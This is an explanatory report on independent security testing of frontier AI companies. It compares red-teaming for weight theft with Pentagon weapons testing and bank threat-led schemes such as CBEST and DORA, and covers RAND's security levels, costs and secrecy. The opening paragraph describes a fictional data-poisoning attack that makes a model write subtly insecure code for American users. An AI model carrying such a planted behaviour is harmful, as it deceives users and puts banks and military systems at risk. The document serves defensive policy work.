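Restoration matters more when the attacker alters the weights instead of copying them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a fictional attack in which foreign agents corrupt a model's training data so that the model writes subtly insecure code for American users. The company could restore an earlier version if it had one and knew when the tampering began. In the story, the tampering goes unnoticed for nine months, and by then the flawed code is in banks and military systems.

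Pentagon testers examine a near-final system, but an AI company changes its clusters and software continually, so a test result would soon be out of date. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that continuous or nearly continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional tests. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating reactor site. A company could also repeat the adversarial phase at important moments, such as before training a much more capable model.

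Some thefts wouldn't involve the weights file. In distillation, a rival trains its own model on the answers of the victim's model, which it may be able to collect as an ordinary customer. Research ideas are even harder to guard, because someone can pass them on in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). A red team could try to talk employees into revealing an idea, but it couldn't use a stand-in file to test whether the idea had left the company.

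No office has the power over AI companies that DOT&E has over Pentagon programs, so a company that hires its own testers can shorten the test, leave out a vulnerable system or keep the result to itself.

### How regulators test banks

Banks are in some ways a better model than weapons, because they are mostly private companies whose systems are already in use. In threat-led testing, analysts work out who would attack a particular bank and how, and testers imitate those attackers on its live systems. British regulators have used such a scheme since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The regulators choose most of the firms to be tested, and each firm hires testers that the Bank has accredited.

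The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes such tests compulsory for many of the most important financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the steps for these tests.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Planning | A small control team inside the bank proposes what to test, and the authority approves it |
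| Threat intelligence, typically about 4 weeks | An outside provider proposes attacks, and the head of the control team selects at least three |
| Covert attack, at least 12 weeks | Testers try to reach agreed targets, called flags, while the defenders don't know about the test |
| Joint review, within 10 weeks of the attack | The testers and defenders replay the attack together and then work as a purple team |
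| Repairs | The bank gives the authority a plan that explains the cause of each weakness and who will fix it |

The authority also has to approve the intelligence report and the attack plan, so it has some of DOT&E's power to stop a weak test before it starts. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. A leg-up has the same advantages and drawbacks as a white card.

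The European Commission puts the phases in the opposite order from the Pentagon, with the adversarial one first. It wants the attack kept secret so that staff are no more alert than usual, which should give better evidence about detection than the Navy's announced tests. But this means testers start without findings from an earlier cooperative search, though 12 weeks of attack and occasional help partly make up for this.

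Banks and AI companies also have less reason than weapon programs to make repairs before the attack, because their customers already depend on the version under test.

For a company that has never had a serious outside test, it probably makes sense to start with a cooperative phase to clear away the basic faults. The company could keep most of the surprise for the later secret attack by limiting the search to a few engineers and not telling the staff who watch for intruders. The order matters less after the first round, because in a repeated cycle each secret attack follows the joint review of the previous one.

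The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* gives an average length of 9 to 12 months for the whole process, including about 14 weeks for the attack phase. At the end, the testers show how far they got in each scenario and estimate what they could have done with more time. An AI company needs much the same information. Testers can also stop at the point where they could launch a destructive attack.

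CBEST has no pass mark, which makes it easier for a bank to be candid. But a government that wanted to know whether a company could safely hold a dangerous model would need a clearer verdict, and a pass mark would give the company more reason to influence the result. The Bank of England already tells testers to report firms that leave out vulnerable systems, warn their security staff about the test or press for a favourable report.

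Even closely supervised firms have trouble noticing when data is stolen. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments and lists weak detection of outgoing data among its main findings, along with badly stored passwords, poor separation between development and live systems, and help desks that didn't check who was calling. Testers succeeded with 469 tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The Bank didn't publish the number of failed attempts, so these figures don't give a success rate. It also didn't say how many firms had each weakness.

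Any of these weaknesses could be serious at an AI company. Poor separation could let an intruder move from a test machine to the model weights, and monitoring outgoing data is the last chance to stop a theft.

### What AI companies have to do now

RAND based its proposals on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. It defines five security levels by which attackers a company could probably stop at each level. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

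| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Security testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Internal reviews |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Compulsory outside reviews and rewards for people who report flaws |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Continuing penetration tests, including of buildings, and an elite outside red team with access to designs and code |
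| 4 | Leading intelligence services in their standard operations | At least everything in level 3 |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | At least everything in level 3 |

RAND defines the security levels by results, but its detailed benchmarks are lists of measures. A company could carry out every measure for level 3 and still have an unnoticed route to the weights, just as a Pentagon system can have authority to operate and still fail a test. RAND presents the lists as guidance, not as a compliance standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends making active attacks a core part of security audits instead of relying only on checklists.

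RAND's experts largely agreed on what criminals could do but differed more about intelligence services, the strongest attackers. Work on the top security level continues, and the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders (level 3), while others have made no public promise. Such a promise is weaker evidence of security than a red team's failed attempt to break in.

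The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, companies that sign it agree to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for their models and buildings throughout a model's life. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has no procedure like DORA's, in which an authority approves each attack plan.

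A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't require them to have an independent team attack those protections. The government AI institutes in Britain and the United States mainly test models, for example to see whether they could help someone build a weapon. A model could do well on such tests even if its weights were stored on a poorly defended server.

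Proposals from 2026 suggest that regular government test attacks on AI companies had not begun, at least publicly. Banerjee and Aarne recommend starting with a pilot of one or two volunteer companies, adding two or three more in the second year, and possibly making tests compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts or critical infrastructure. They want intelligence agencies to attack each company's networks and want specialist firms to try to corrupt its models, because few teams can do both.

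Gekker and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no common standard existed for elite red-teaming of AI companies. They want a standard that specifies the team's size, skills, time and permissions, since a company could otherwise pay for a weak test and still say it had passed. They also suggest deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for other serious ones, followed by a retest. The experts they consulted ranked this standard second among the most cost-effective steps in AI security.

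Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. The authors disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The paper also shares two authors with the 2024 study, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than if separate groups had written them.

### Cost, secrecy, scarce testers and live systems

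Realistically imitating the strongest attackers would be too expensive. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that a level 3 attack costs up to $1 million and involves about ten people, while a level 4 attack costs up to $10 million and involves about 100 people over a year. A level 5 attack could involve 1,000 people over several years and cost nearly $1 billion.

Testers can avoid much of this cost by starting partway through the attack. Gekker and colleagues propose giving the red team an insider's login, entry to a building, or the network access that a secret software flaw would provide. The test would then show what a state could do after getting in, but not how hard it would be to get in. Skipping the early stages is reasonable for level 5, because a company that plans for such attackers should assume that they will get in somewhere. At level 3, testers should include the early stages, since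 good defences might stop a criminal there.

Banerjee and Aarne would give the team full access and plenty of time at first, then reduce its advantages in later rounds. This would show how much help an attacker needs to beat the defenders. But the defenders would also improve with practice, so the team might fail in a later round because the defenders had more experience, not because it had lost access.

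Secrecy is a harder problem. A list of routes to the weights would be almost as useful to a thief as a stolen password, and the testers would become targets. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want the results classified and anonymized lessons shared with other companies. The Bank of England has firms remove technical details before they send reports to the regulator, and EU rules require testers to securely delete the passwords they captured. These precautions reduce the risk, but the public has to trust the regulator, as it already has to trust DOT&E about most of its findings. A regulator could at least publish the date and length of each test, the class of attacker and whether the company had finished its repairs.

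Testers good enough to imitate a foreign intelligence service are scarce, and the Pentagon already has too few. But only a few companies build the most advanced models. If five of them each faced a 14-week attack every year, the attacks would take 70 team-weeks. Two full-time teams could cover that, though planning and reports would add to the work. Keeping those teams would be harder, because the companies under test could offer the testers better-paid jobs.

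Attacks on live systems can interrupt services or damage data. A bank's control team can suspend a test when this seems likely, and an AI company could appoint a similar team. The danger also depends on what the red team is trying to do. Copying a stand-in file changes very little, so testers could attempt it on the live network, where the real defenders are at work. Tampering could ruin a training run that had cost millions of dollars, so Banerjee and Aarne would confine it to separate test equipment. They say they don't know whether the results would be realistic enough.
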